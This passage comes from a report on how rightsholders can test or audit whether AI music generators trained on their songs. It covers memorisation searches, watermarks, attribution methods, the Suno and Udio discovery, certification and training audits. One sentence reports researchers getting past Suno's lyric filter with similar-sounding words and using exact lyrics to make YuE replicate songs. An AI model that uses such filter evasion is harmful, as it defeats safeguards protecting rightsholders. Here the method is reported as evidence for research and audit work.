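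Repeating the same test would not help much, because an unusual recording that happens to look like training data will probably look that way every time.

### Testing a whole catalogue

A weak signal can become strong when a record label combines it across many recordings. In dataset inference, the tester scores each recording in a catalogue, scores an equal number of recordings the model did not train on, and checks whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. Proboszcz and colleagues accepted a result only if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time. They needed 20 clips for TANGO, 300 items each for AudioLDM2 and FIGARO, and 900 clips for AudioGen.

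Most artists do not have enough recordings for this kind of test, but media companies do. A musician could cut 50 songs into 900 ten-second pieces, but pieces of the same song resemble each other, so they would provide less evidence than 900 separate recordings.

The comparison recordings are harder to find. They must resemble the catalogue in everything except their use in training, or the test may detect a difference in style or production instead. A label could use songs it recorded but never released, but these may be rougher-sounding demos. Proboszcz and colleagues want developers to set aside recordings for such comparisons and publish a list of them. Their method also requires inside access, so it can't be used on Suno or Udio. A positive result would show that the developer probably used a substantial part of the catalogue, but not whether it used "Second Ferry".

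### Searching outputs for copies

A memorisation test checks a model's output for training material. The tester generates many songs, uses software to compare each one with a set of reference recordings, and then has people listen to the closest pairs. A developer can compare the output with its whole training set, but a record label can compare it only with its own songs and any others it has copies of.

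In *Generation or Replication*, an early systematic study of this kind, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) trained versions of TANGO on different amounts of audio, prompted each one with the captions of its own training clips, and compared the outputs with the clips.

- With 1,000 training clips, over 90% of outputs were almost identical to a training clip.
- With 5,000 clips, they used two ways of measuring similarity, and each flagged 178 outputs. Listening confirmed 31 copies from one and 28 from the other, with only two in common.
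- With the full set of about 45,000 clips, they estimated 5 to 10 copies per 10,000.

Each version trained for the same number of steps, so the version with the smallest dataset trained on each clip about 45 times as often as the version with the full dataset. In the middle result, the two measures together found 57 copies, but each missed about half of them, which shows how much a search can miss.

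Evans and colleagues ran a similar search on Stable Audio Open's outputs. They generated audio from 11,000 prompts in the training set, ranked the results by similarity to the training data, and found no copies among those they listened to. They measured similarity with CLAP, a model that embeds sound and text. Later work suggests that CLAP is poor at finding copied music.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 994 instrumental parts generated by MixAudio, a model from the South Korean company Neutune, where most of the researchers work. At least one of four search tools flagged 171 parts, and three listeners confirmed that 32 of these reproduced training recordings. Neutune's own tool, musicDNA, which compares compositions, found 29 of the 32 but also raised 30 false alarms. CLAP found one of the 32. A test previously used by MusicGen's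 developers, which looks for matching number sequences, flagged four parts, all of them unrelated to the recordings they supposedly copied.

The researchers did the listening, and musicDNA helped to choose the parts they heard, so the comparison may overstate how well musicDNA works. In 31 of the 32 cases, the recording was in the training set twice and one copy had supplied the audio prompt, so MixAudio may have been following the prompt rather than reproducing memorised training data. CLAP's failure is still informative, because CLAP also helped to choose the parts and nearly everything it flagged was unrelated. A developer that reports finding no memorisation should therefore say which tool it used and how many known copies that tool can find.

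### What a missing copy shows

In the full-size TANGO experiment, every prompt came from a clip in the training set, yet at least 99.9% of outputs were not recognisable copies. Concluding from the lack of a copy that a clip was not used would have been wrong almost every time.

The prompt strongly affects whether a model reproduces a recording it trained on. Apart from the duplicates, Kim and colleagues found one clear reproduction. It reappeared in all eight attempts when they gave MixAudio the accompaniment used in training, and in none of eight attempts without it. Giving a model the lyrics can have the same effect for full songs. According to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), earlier researchers got YuE, an open song generator, to replicate songs by giving it their exact lyrics, and got past Suno's lyric filter with similar-sounding words. The label could try both with "Second Ferry", but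 if neither produced a copy, another prompt still might.

The number of attempts also matters. If 300 outputs from one prompt contain no copy, a record label can be 95% confident that the prompt produces copies less than about 1% of the time, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

Developers can also reduce copying without removing anything from the training set. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) reports that steering Stable Audio Open away from its training data during generation reduced replication without much loss of quality. This helps musicians whose songs the model would otherwise reproduce, but it can also remove the best evidence that the model was trained on those songs.

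A copy in a model's output may come from a different source than the label suspects. Kim and colleagues distinguish outputs that reproduce the sound of a recording from those that reproduce only the composition. If Suno generated the melody of "Second Ferry" with another singer and a piano, that would be evidence that it had learned Ilse and Dan's composition, possibly from a cover. A close match to Dan's voice and the drummer's playing would point to the label's recording, or to a fan's copy of it. Some resemblance isn't evidence of copying, since many songs share chord progressions.

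### Marking recordings before release

A label could instead hide a signal in its recordings and later check whether a generator reproduces it. Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested this on the smallest version of MusicGen in *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*. They trained one copy further on clips from MusicCaps, half of them marked, and a second copy on the same clips without marks. They then had both copies continue the openings of 200 marked clips and measured how well a detector could distinguish the two copies' continuations.

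| Mark | Noticeable to listeners | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Tone at 440 Hz | Yes | 78% |
| Tone at 10 Hz, below human hearing | No | 71% |
| AudioSeal, a neural watermark, applied once | No | 49% |
| AudioSeal applied 50 times | Yes, with badly degraded sound | 71% |

AudioSeal failed because MusicGen's codec removed most of the watermark. AudioSeal's own detector was right only 57% of the time on audio that had been through the codec. Applying the watermark repeatedly made it survive but ruined the music. The 10 Hz tone survived, but a developer could remove it by filtering out very low frequencies, a routine step in audio processing. A mark near the top of human hearing would also disappear, because MusicGen works with audio sampled at 32,000 times a second, which cannot hold frequencies above 16,000 Hz. A developer could destroy a mark in any of these ways without knowing it existed. Modrzejewski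 and colleagues cite a benchmark in which neural codecs were the hardest treatment for watermarks to survive, even for those designed to resist them.

*Hidden Echoes Survive Training in Audio To Audio Generative Instrument Models* (2024) describes a simpler mark, a faint echo with a chosen delay, that remained detectable in the output of models trained on the marked audio. Musicians could add such an echo without a neural network. However, the experiments used models that turn one sound into another, not song generators trained on millions of tracks.

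The biggest obstacle is probably how little of the training music a label could mark. When Epple and colleagues marked 10% of their clips, the AUC for the 440 Hz tone fell from 78% to 68%. The smallest share they tried was 1%, but a label with 1,000 marked tracks in a corpus of 100 million would account for 0.001%. They also trained their model on the marked clips at the very end, when it was least likely to forget them. And a label cannot mark the copies of "Second Ferry" that people already have.

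If a mark did survive, it could be unusually good evidence, because the label would control the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the label picks one of 1,000 possible marks at random, deposits a sealed document naming it, and later measures how strongly all 1,000 appear in the generator's output. If the generator never trained on the marked tracks, the chosen mark has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The label needs neither a clean version of the model nor a set of comparison songs. One of Epple and colleagues' results suggests that generators can learn a specific mark, since the version trained on the 440 Hz tone was no better than the clean one at continuing an 880 Hz tone. But they prompted their models with marked audio, so the label could repeat their procedure only on a service that accepts audio uploads.

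### Estimating which recordings influenced an output

Training-data attribution scores each recording for its contribution to a particular output. Similarity-based methods compare embeddings of the output and the recording. They need little compute, and the label could use one on Suno's songs, but a recording that was never in the training data may also score high because it is in the same style as the output.

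Influence-based methods estimate how a model's output would have changed if the developer had left a particular recording out of the training data. Finding the exact change requires retraining the model without the recording, which takes far too much computation to do for every song. Most methods instead calculate how the recording and the output would each change the model's parameters in training, and give a high score when the two changes point in the same direction. This requires access to the parameters and the training recordings, so an outsider cannot do it on a commercial service.

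Researchers can check these estimates on small models by retraining the models on random parts of the data and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score 0. The study *ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) tested four methods this way on a model that writes piano music as digital scores. The best method scored 0.32 and the others scored between 0.09 and 0.15. The study also examined a model that generates audio, which was too expensive to retrain, and found that several methods ranked nearly the same training tracks highest whatever the output was.

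Sony AI, whose parent group also owns one of the labels suing Suno, has an interest in being able to trace a model's output to its training data. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026), its researchers Serrà, Goswami and colleagues write that current methods are not reliable or robust enough for real use. They propose making a copy of the model forget one generated item, then checking which training items the copy predicts worse than before. Their method beat earlier ones on three sets of images, none larger than 64 by 64 pixels, but they have not yet shown that it works on songs.

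A November 2026 study by Han, Liu and colleagues, *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, examines why scores favour the same recordings. They continued training two versions each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, another open generator, on 30,000 ten-second segments from MTG-Jamendo, and generated 480 outputs from each. They split every segment's score into a global part shared by all outputs, a group part shared by a cluster of outputs, and a part specific to one output.

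The global part made up between 1.4% and 65% of the variation in scores, depending on the model and the method, compared with 0.2% expected by chance. To check that the parts reflected real influence, Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores for each part and retrained the models. In every case, this made the affected outputs less likely than removing 3,000 random segments did.

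The groups did not correspond to genre or to simple measures of sound, so influence is not the same as musical similarity. A recording can influence a model without resembling anything it generates, and a recording that sounds like an output may have contributed little. Any payment based on a single score would also reward some recordings for every song the service generates.

The specific part, which seems the fairest basis for crediting a particular song, is also unstable. When Han and colleagues defined the groups by genre instead of by the scores, between 20% and 57% of the 50 highest-scoring segments changed, depending on the model and the method. An artist could gain or lose credit because an analyst changed one setting. The same calculation would give a score to a song that was never in the training set, so a score cannot show that a developer used "Second Ferry".

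### Recording inputs and auditing outputs

Kim and colleagues avoid estimating influence by logging all the audio that goes into each generation. Their system, MixAudio, accepts no text. A user supplies a short recording for each instrument and, if adding to an existing track, a mix of the parts already there.

The researchers swapped one logged input at a time to test whether the inputs shaped the result. When they replaced the short recording, the new part's timbre similarity to the replacement rose from 0.63 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 measured between a part and its own prompt. When they replaced the mix, the harmony followed the new one and the timbre hardly changed. In the audit of 994 parts, they then looked for reproductions that the log did not explain and found one whose owner was not already in the log.

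This is good evidence that the log identifies the recordings a user chose to imitate. It does not cover what the model learned from the rest of its training data, except where the model reproduces something outright. The audit also left out bass and drums, and MixAudio generates no vocals, which Kim and colleagues expect to lead to more copying of compositions. They warn against trusting the records without checking them. Even so, a service built this way could show the small label that someone had used "Second Ferry" as an input on a given day, which no test of a text-based generator can do.

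### Grounds for an inquiry and grounds for a finding

An inquiry needs much weaker evidence than a finding because a mistake does less harm. If the distributor sends the developer its 129 flagged tracks and asks which ones it used, a developer with a searchable index can answer quickly, and the 99 false alarms harm nobody. A 23% chance that a flag is right seems ample for such a request. A positive catalogue test, or one output with a recognisable piece of a song's melody, would also justify it. A similarity score alone would not, because the label could find songs in the same style on any service.

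A finding that a developer trained on a song can cost the developer a great deal of money. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and a single membership test rarely meets that standard on its own. A close copy of a long, distinctive passage in the model's output can meet it, and so can a secret mark that ranks first among the alternatives tested, provided that the claimant reports every attempt and not only the successes.

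For "Second Ferry", the label and the writers could fix their prompts in advance, enter the lyrics 150 times, and keep all 300 outputs. They would do the same with ten songs in a similar style that were first published after the model's release. Listeners would then compare each output with the original melody, without knowing which songs were which. If they recognised "Second Ferry" in 12 of its 300 outputs and none of the other ten songs in 3,000, neither chance nor the lyrics would explain the matches well. GEMA ran no such comparison against Suno, but Suno had admitted using GEMA's songs.

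That result would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on Ilse and Dan's composition. To show that the developer had used the label's recording and not a cover, the outputs would also have to reproduce something found only in that recording, such as the drummer's fill before the last chorus.

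## Inspection of training data by courts, auditors and certifiers

If the small label could search the developer's files, it would not need to generate thousands of songs to test for "Second Ferry". In the United States, people who sue a developer can get that access through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Universal and Sony have searched Suno's training data this way, and Sony has searched Udio's. Certifiers and contractual auditors also examine developers' records, but they can't force a developer to hand them over.

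### How the labels searched Suno's files

In April 2024 the record labels' trade body, the RIAA, asked Suno for a complete list of the material used to develop its models. Suno refused, and the labels sued in June. Without access to the data, they entered prompts describing the decade, genre, topic and artist of famous recordings, and noted which recordings the outputs resembled. They identified 560 recordings to sue over from these results and from some soundalikes reported in the press.

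The labels asked for the training data and code of Suno's models in August 2024. They first saw the data on 15 April 2025 in a secure room at the office of Suno's lawyers, according to UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026). The data ran to petabytes, or millions of gigabytes.

The labels used Audible Magic to identify the recordings. The company compares audio fingerprints with a database of recordings supplied by rightsholders. The labels' experts spent two weeks in the secure room computing a fingerprint for every audio file, then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic. For each match, the results listed the artist, the title, the ISRC and the company that had supplied the reference recording. The labels could therefore find the ISRC even for a file that Suno had taken from YouTube without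 any codes.

The experts found matches for millions of recordings from Universal and Sony companies. Prompting had produced only 560, which shows how little outsiders can learn from a model's outputs.

A match identifies a recording but doesn't prove who owns it. Sony's staff compared the matched ISRCs with copyright registrations by hand and removed recordings whose US rights had clearly expired. Universal's staff checked some of its recordings with artists' representatives. The labels stopped at 61,026 recordings, which they called a small fraction of the total.

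### Why it took so long

The labels received the results on 15 January 2026, almost 21 months after the RIAA's letter. Suno blames the labels for most of the delay in its *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), and the labels blame Suno.

| Period | The labels' account | Suno's account |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2024: request for a list | Suno refused to give any information | The RIAA also wanted details of other companies' music and did not promise confidentiality |
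| August 2024 to April 2025: rules for access | Suno would show the data only under very limited conditions | Suno sent draft rules in January, and the labels took almost a month to answer one set of changes |
| May to October 2025: rules for matching | Suno agreed to the fingerprinting, then withdrew its consent in July | The labels' plan was technically vague, and they wanted Suno to concede that they owned the matched recordings |
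| January to May 2026: choosing recordings | Staff had to check tens of thousands of files by hand | The labels had already told the court that their recordings in Audible Magic's database matched their registrations |

Suno's account of the access negotiations starts in January 2025, five months after the labels first asked for the data. But the labels did not explain how they would use Audible Magic until May 2025. They also wanted to see matches for other companies' music. Suno reasonably opposed this, and in October the labels agreed to a procedure that hid those matches.

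The fingerprinting and matching took two months, from 3 November to 2 January. The two sides spent most of the remaining time negotiating access, so an auditor with an access procedure already in place could work much faster.

### From 560 recordings to a second suit

In May 2026 the labels asked to add the 61,026 recordings to their case. Suno objected that the labels would have to prove ownership of each one, with contracts that might be decades old, and that this would delay a ruling on fair use. It told the court that they should file a separate suit instead.

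Judge F. Dennis Saylor agreed on 18 August, writing that the extra recordings would have "obvious consequences of complexity and delay", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. The labels filed the separate suit over 60,202 recordings on 18 September. On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause that suit until he rules on fair use in the original case, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). The request still appears to be pending.

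Suno has a reasonable argument for a pause, since both cases depend on the same defence and Saylor had mentioned the possibility himself. But a pause would also delay any examination of who owns the 60,202 recordings. Suno says it is preserving the relevant data, which the labels would need for any later inspection.

### Suno's admission and its defence

Suno told the labels in May 2025 that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. It formally admitted this in its answer of 1 September 2026, where it named the download program YT-DLP (Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI*). It repeated the admission in October in the labels' second suit and said it did not know whether the labels owned the recordings (PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026)).

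Suno denies that the downloading was unlawful. Judge Saylor has let the labels claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's technical protection, but he wants evidence of how the protection and the download program work, because the program might access the audio by authorised means. If the downloading was unlawful, the labels could also use the Anthropic ruling on pirated books against Suno's fair use defence, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after judge gives all clear* (2026).

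Suno argues that any copying was fair use because it happened in "a back-end technological process, invisible to the public" and served to create a new product. This is a legitimate argument about market harm, since nobody listens to a training file instead of buying the song. But Suno is also relying on the same secrecy that prevents musicians from discovering the copying.

Suno also argues that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce damages to $200 per recording. For 60,202 recordings, that would be about $12 million, compared with a maximum of about $9 billion.

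### The Warner settlement

Universal and Sony also asked for Suno's settlement with Warner and its plans for licensing training data. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson denied the request for the settlement documents because he found that the terms had little relevance and that disclosing them could discourage other companies from settling (Levenson, 2026, *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes*).

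The labels objected that Warner and Suno had agreed a licence for future models as well as settling past claims. Suno replied that disclosing the terms would give its remaining opponents a "strategic blueprint" for their own negotiations, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. The labels' description of the deal seems more accurate, since a licence for new models is an ordinary commercial agreement, but Suno's concern about negotiations is also real. The objection appears unresolved.

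The labels have given Suno copies of their completed licences with AI developers. Levenson cited these licences when he rejected Suno's request for documents about failed negotiations.

If the labels cannot see the Warner agreement even with a court's help, Warner's own artists have little chance of learning its terms on deletion, audits or payment.

### Sony's cases against Udio

In its New York case against Udio, Sony inspected Udio's training data and asked to add 30,442 recordings to the 333 already in the case. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 29 June 2026, saying that Sony could pursue them elsewhere, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

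Sony filed a second suit against Udio on 20 July over 30,117 recordings. Sony says that these are a small portion of what Udio copied and that Udio concealed the contents of its data, according to Mixmag's *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks*.

Hellerstein had already let Sony's claim about YouTube's protection proceed in April (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026). In May he allowed a similar claim by independent musicians that also covers Spotify (MLex, *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians*, 2026).

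### Who benefits from discovery

The inspection of Suno's data may have produced the most detailed index of a commercial music corpus that anyone outside the company has had, but almost nobody can use it. The labels' experts received the full match results, including matches for companies outside the case, but anonymised those matches before giving the results to Universal and Sony. If Suno trained on "Second Ferry" and its label's distributor had registered it with Audible Magic, the song was probably in the full results, but the label would never hear about it. Even the number of fingerprints is redacted in the public version of the labels' memorandum.

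The procedure also did little for songwriters. It matched recordings and returned ISRCs, so Ilse and Dan would have needed a link from the recording to their composition. Nor does it cover Suno's current model, v6, which was released eight months after the inspection ended. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the labels say Suno trained v6 indirectly on unlicensed music. Levenson considered the use of recordings in versions 4.5 to 5 relevant, but left the two sides to agree on what Suno would hand over.

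Other rightsholders can use what becomes public in court. On 21 October the music company Reservoir sued Suno over 1,050 compositions and cited one of Suno's court answers in its complaint, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026). Companies that own rights in Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music sued Suno in November, according to Chen's *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (2026).

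Independent musicians are also suing Suno, including the country artist Tony Justice, whose proposed class action could eventually cover musicians who never hired a lawyer. In August, Saylor let most claims in a case against Suno continue, although Suno argued that the musicians had to identify specific outputs resembling their songs (MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026)). The ruling makes it easier for small plaintiffs to reach discovery.

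Cost remains a barrier because the small label would need lawyers, experts who could work in a secure room and a fingerprinting service to search for one recording. US law normally allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the work with the Copyright Office in time. Otherwise the label would have to prove its actual loss or Suno's profit from the recording, and either would probably be far smaller than the cost of the search.

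Discovery is also slow. The two sides must file motions for a ruling without trial, including on fair use, by 22 June 2027, almost three years after the labels sued. The court had previously set deadlines in January and April 2027.

### What a certificate covers

Developers can submit to scrutiny voluntarily, through certification. Fairly Trained, a non-profit, certifies generative models whose developers do not use copyrighted work without a licence. Ed Newton-Rex, who had led the audio team at Stability AI, founded it in January 2024. He had left the company because he disagreed with its view that training on copyrighted work is fair use.

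Under the criteria Fairly Trained published at its launch, all training data must be supplied for training by a party with the necessary rights, available under an open licence that allows the use, in the public domain, or owned by the developer. The developer must also have a process for checking its suppliers' rights and keep records of the data used in each training run.

Applicants explain in writing how they meet these criteria, and Fairly Trained reviews the explanation. Applicants pay for the assessment through a fee based on their revenue. The published process does not include fingerprinting the audio or searching the applicant's servers for other files. Fairly Trained can judge whether the explanation is complete and consistent, but it has to trust that it describes the data actually used. It can withdraw a certificate if it learns otherwise.

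The first nine certified companies included the music services Boomy, Endel and Soundful, along with Bria, whose training summary for its image generator scored well in the study of EU disclosures. Developers that rely on fair use cannot qualify, which rules out the Suno models in the labels' original case. Companies with the cleanest data have the most reason to apply, so certification distinguishes them from competitors but provides no information about developers that never apply.

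For a musician who has licensed nothing, a valid certificate can be more useful than a disclosure that names datasets. If the musician knows that neither they nor anyone acting for them has licensed their work, the certificate implies that the developer did not use it. But a label or distributor might have licensed the recording without telling them. The musician would also need to check that the certificate covers the current model.

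Certification also depends on how far back the certifier traces the data. A company's terms of service could make it the owner of every generated song in its corpus, even if the model that generated them was trained on unlicensed music. A certifier that checked only ownership would pass that corpus, so the criteria need a rule on synthetic music.

### Contractual audits and attribution firms

A label that licenses music for AI training can write a right of inspection into the contract. Recording contracts have long given many artists a similar right to have an accountant examine the label's books. The artist usually pays for this, but some contracts shift the cost to the label if the accountant finds a large enough underpayment. A training licence could use the same rule, which would make inspection more affordable for smaller licensors.

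An accountant who checks royalties mostly compares payments with sales, but an auditor of a training licence also has to look for unreported uses, such as training a second model on the same files. That requires access to storage and training logs, which developers will resist for the reasons Suno gave. The contract should therefore specify where the auditor works, which software they may run and what they may take away. Universal, Sony and Suno needed months to agree on these points after the lawsuit began.

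Attribution firms monitor more continuously. Stim's licence lets the developer choose only a firm that Stim has approved. This is better than letting the developer choose freely, because a firm that wants to stay approved has to satisfy both Stim and the developer. If the developer pays, though, the firm still has a reason to avoid findings that might make it lose the contract.

An attribution firm can also produce precise results from incomplete data. Suppose a developer tells the firm about 100,000 licensed tracks but also trains on a million unlicensed ones. If the firm scores only the tracks it knows about and makes the scores add up to 100%, it will divide all the credit among the licensed tracks, and the musicians who receive payments will see nothing wrong.

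Audible Magic shows how hard it is to find a fully independent company to inspect training data. It searched Suno's data for recordings it holds from Universal and Sony, and since October 2024 it has also been Suno's partner for screening users' uploads. Nothing suggests that this partnership affected the matches, but anyone using the results as a public audit would need to know that the company has commercial relationships to protect on both sides.

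### What an independent audit would need

An audit that served people outside the contract would combine parts of these systems. The developer would first have to freeze its list of training files. For each file, it would record a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents), the source, the date of the copy and the legal basis for using it. Before training, it would compute one checksum for the whole list and publish it, though the list itself could stay confidential. If anyone later changed an entry, the list would no longer produce the published checksum.

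The auditor would then fingerprint every file at the developer's premises, as the labels' experts did, and check that the files match the checksums. Sampling would not be enough to find individual songs. If an auditor checked 3,000 random files and found no unlicensed music, they could be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of the corpus was unlicensed. In a corpus of 100 million songs, almost 100,000 songs could still be unlicensed.

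A neutral database would accept recordings from any musician for free and combine them with the catalogues of labels and collecting societies. It would also need to link recordings to compositions and use software that compares melodies to find covers. The auditor should tell every rightsholder with a match, not just those who paid for the search. The label could then learn that the developer had used "Second Ferry" without seeing any other company's songs.

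Next, the auditor would compare the matches with the developer's licences. For "Second Ferry", the licence would have to cover the recording, Ilse's and Dan's shares of the composition, and the model in question. If the developer relied on a legal exception, the auditor would check how it obtained the copy and whether a refusal existed at the time. Samples are more useful at this step, because one contract may cover thousands of songs and an error in it will probably affect many of them.

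Someone other than the developer should choose the auditor. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or a joint body of rightsholders and developers could assign the audits. Large rightsholders would also need to provide ownership information, since an auditor cannot confirm a licence without knowing who owns the song.

All of this is possible with existing technology. The labels' experts fingerprinted Suno's files in two weeks, and developers already compute checksums to remove duplicates. Agreeing on who gets access and who pays is harder.

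### Proving that the list is complete

No one has found a way to prove that a developer trained only on the files it listed. A checksum proves that the list has not changed since the developer published it, but the developer could have left 10 million songs off the list. An auditor who checked the listed files would still find them all genuine and properly licensed.

Courts can uncover hidden sources indirectly. In discovery, lawyers can read the training code to see which folders it uses, question engineers under oath and search internal messages. Levenson allowed the labels to look for documents in which Suno contrasted collecting music "legally" with scraping YouTube, even if the documents concerned earlier products. Penalties for concealing evidence discourage lying, but these methods still depend on someone having written something down or being willing to talk. Private auditors, and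 regulators that only review a summary, have less power to use them.

Statistical tests on the finished model cannot confirm that the list of training recordings is complete, because they miss most of the recordings a model trained on. Retraining the model from the list and comparing the results would be a more direct check, but would cost about as much as the original training.

Researchers have proposed a version that takes less computation, in which the developer saves copies of the model throughout training and the auditor reruns a few randomly chosen stretches between them. If the developer used only the listed files, each rerun should produce a model close to the next saved copy. Suppose the auditor reruns 50 of 1,000 stretches, about 5% of the computation. If the developer used unlisted music in 100 stretches, the auditor would almost certainly rerun at least one of them. If the developer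 used it in only ten, the chance would be about 40%. In a corpus of 100 million songs that the model sees once each, ten stretches could contain a million songs.

An auditor can rerun part of a model's training to check whether the developer used only the listed music, but the rerun might miss a few extra songs even if it covers the part where they were used. Computers can produce slightly different results from the same training data, and the auditor has to allow for this. If a developer added a single song to one short stretch of training, the audit would almost certainly miss it. The auditor would also have to confirm that the model started from random parameters, not from an older model that had already learned from unlisted music. The developer could also continue training the model after the audit and offer the new version under the old name, so the auditor would need to check that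 the model on the developer's servers is the one it audited, and repeat the check after every update.
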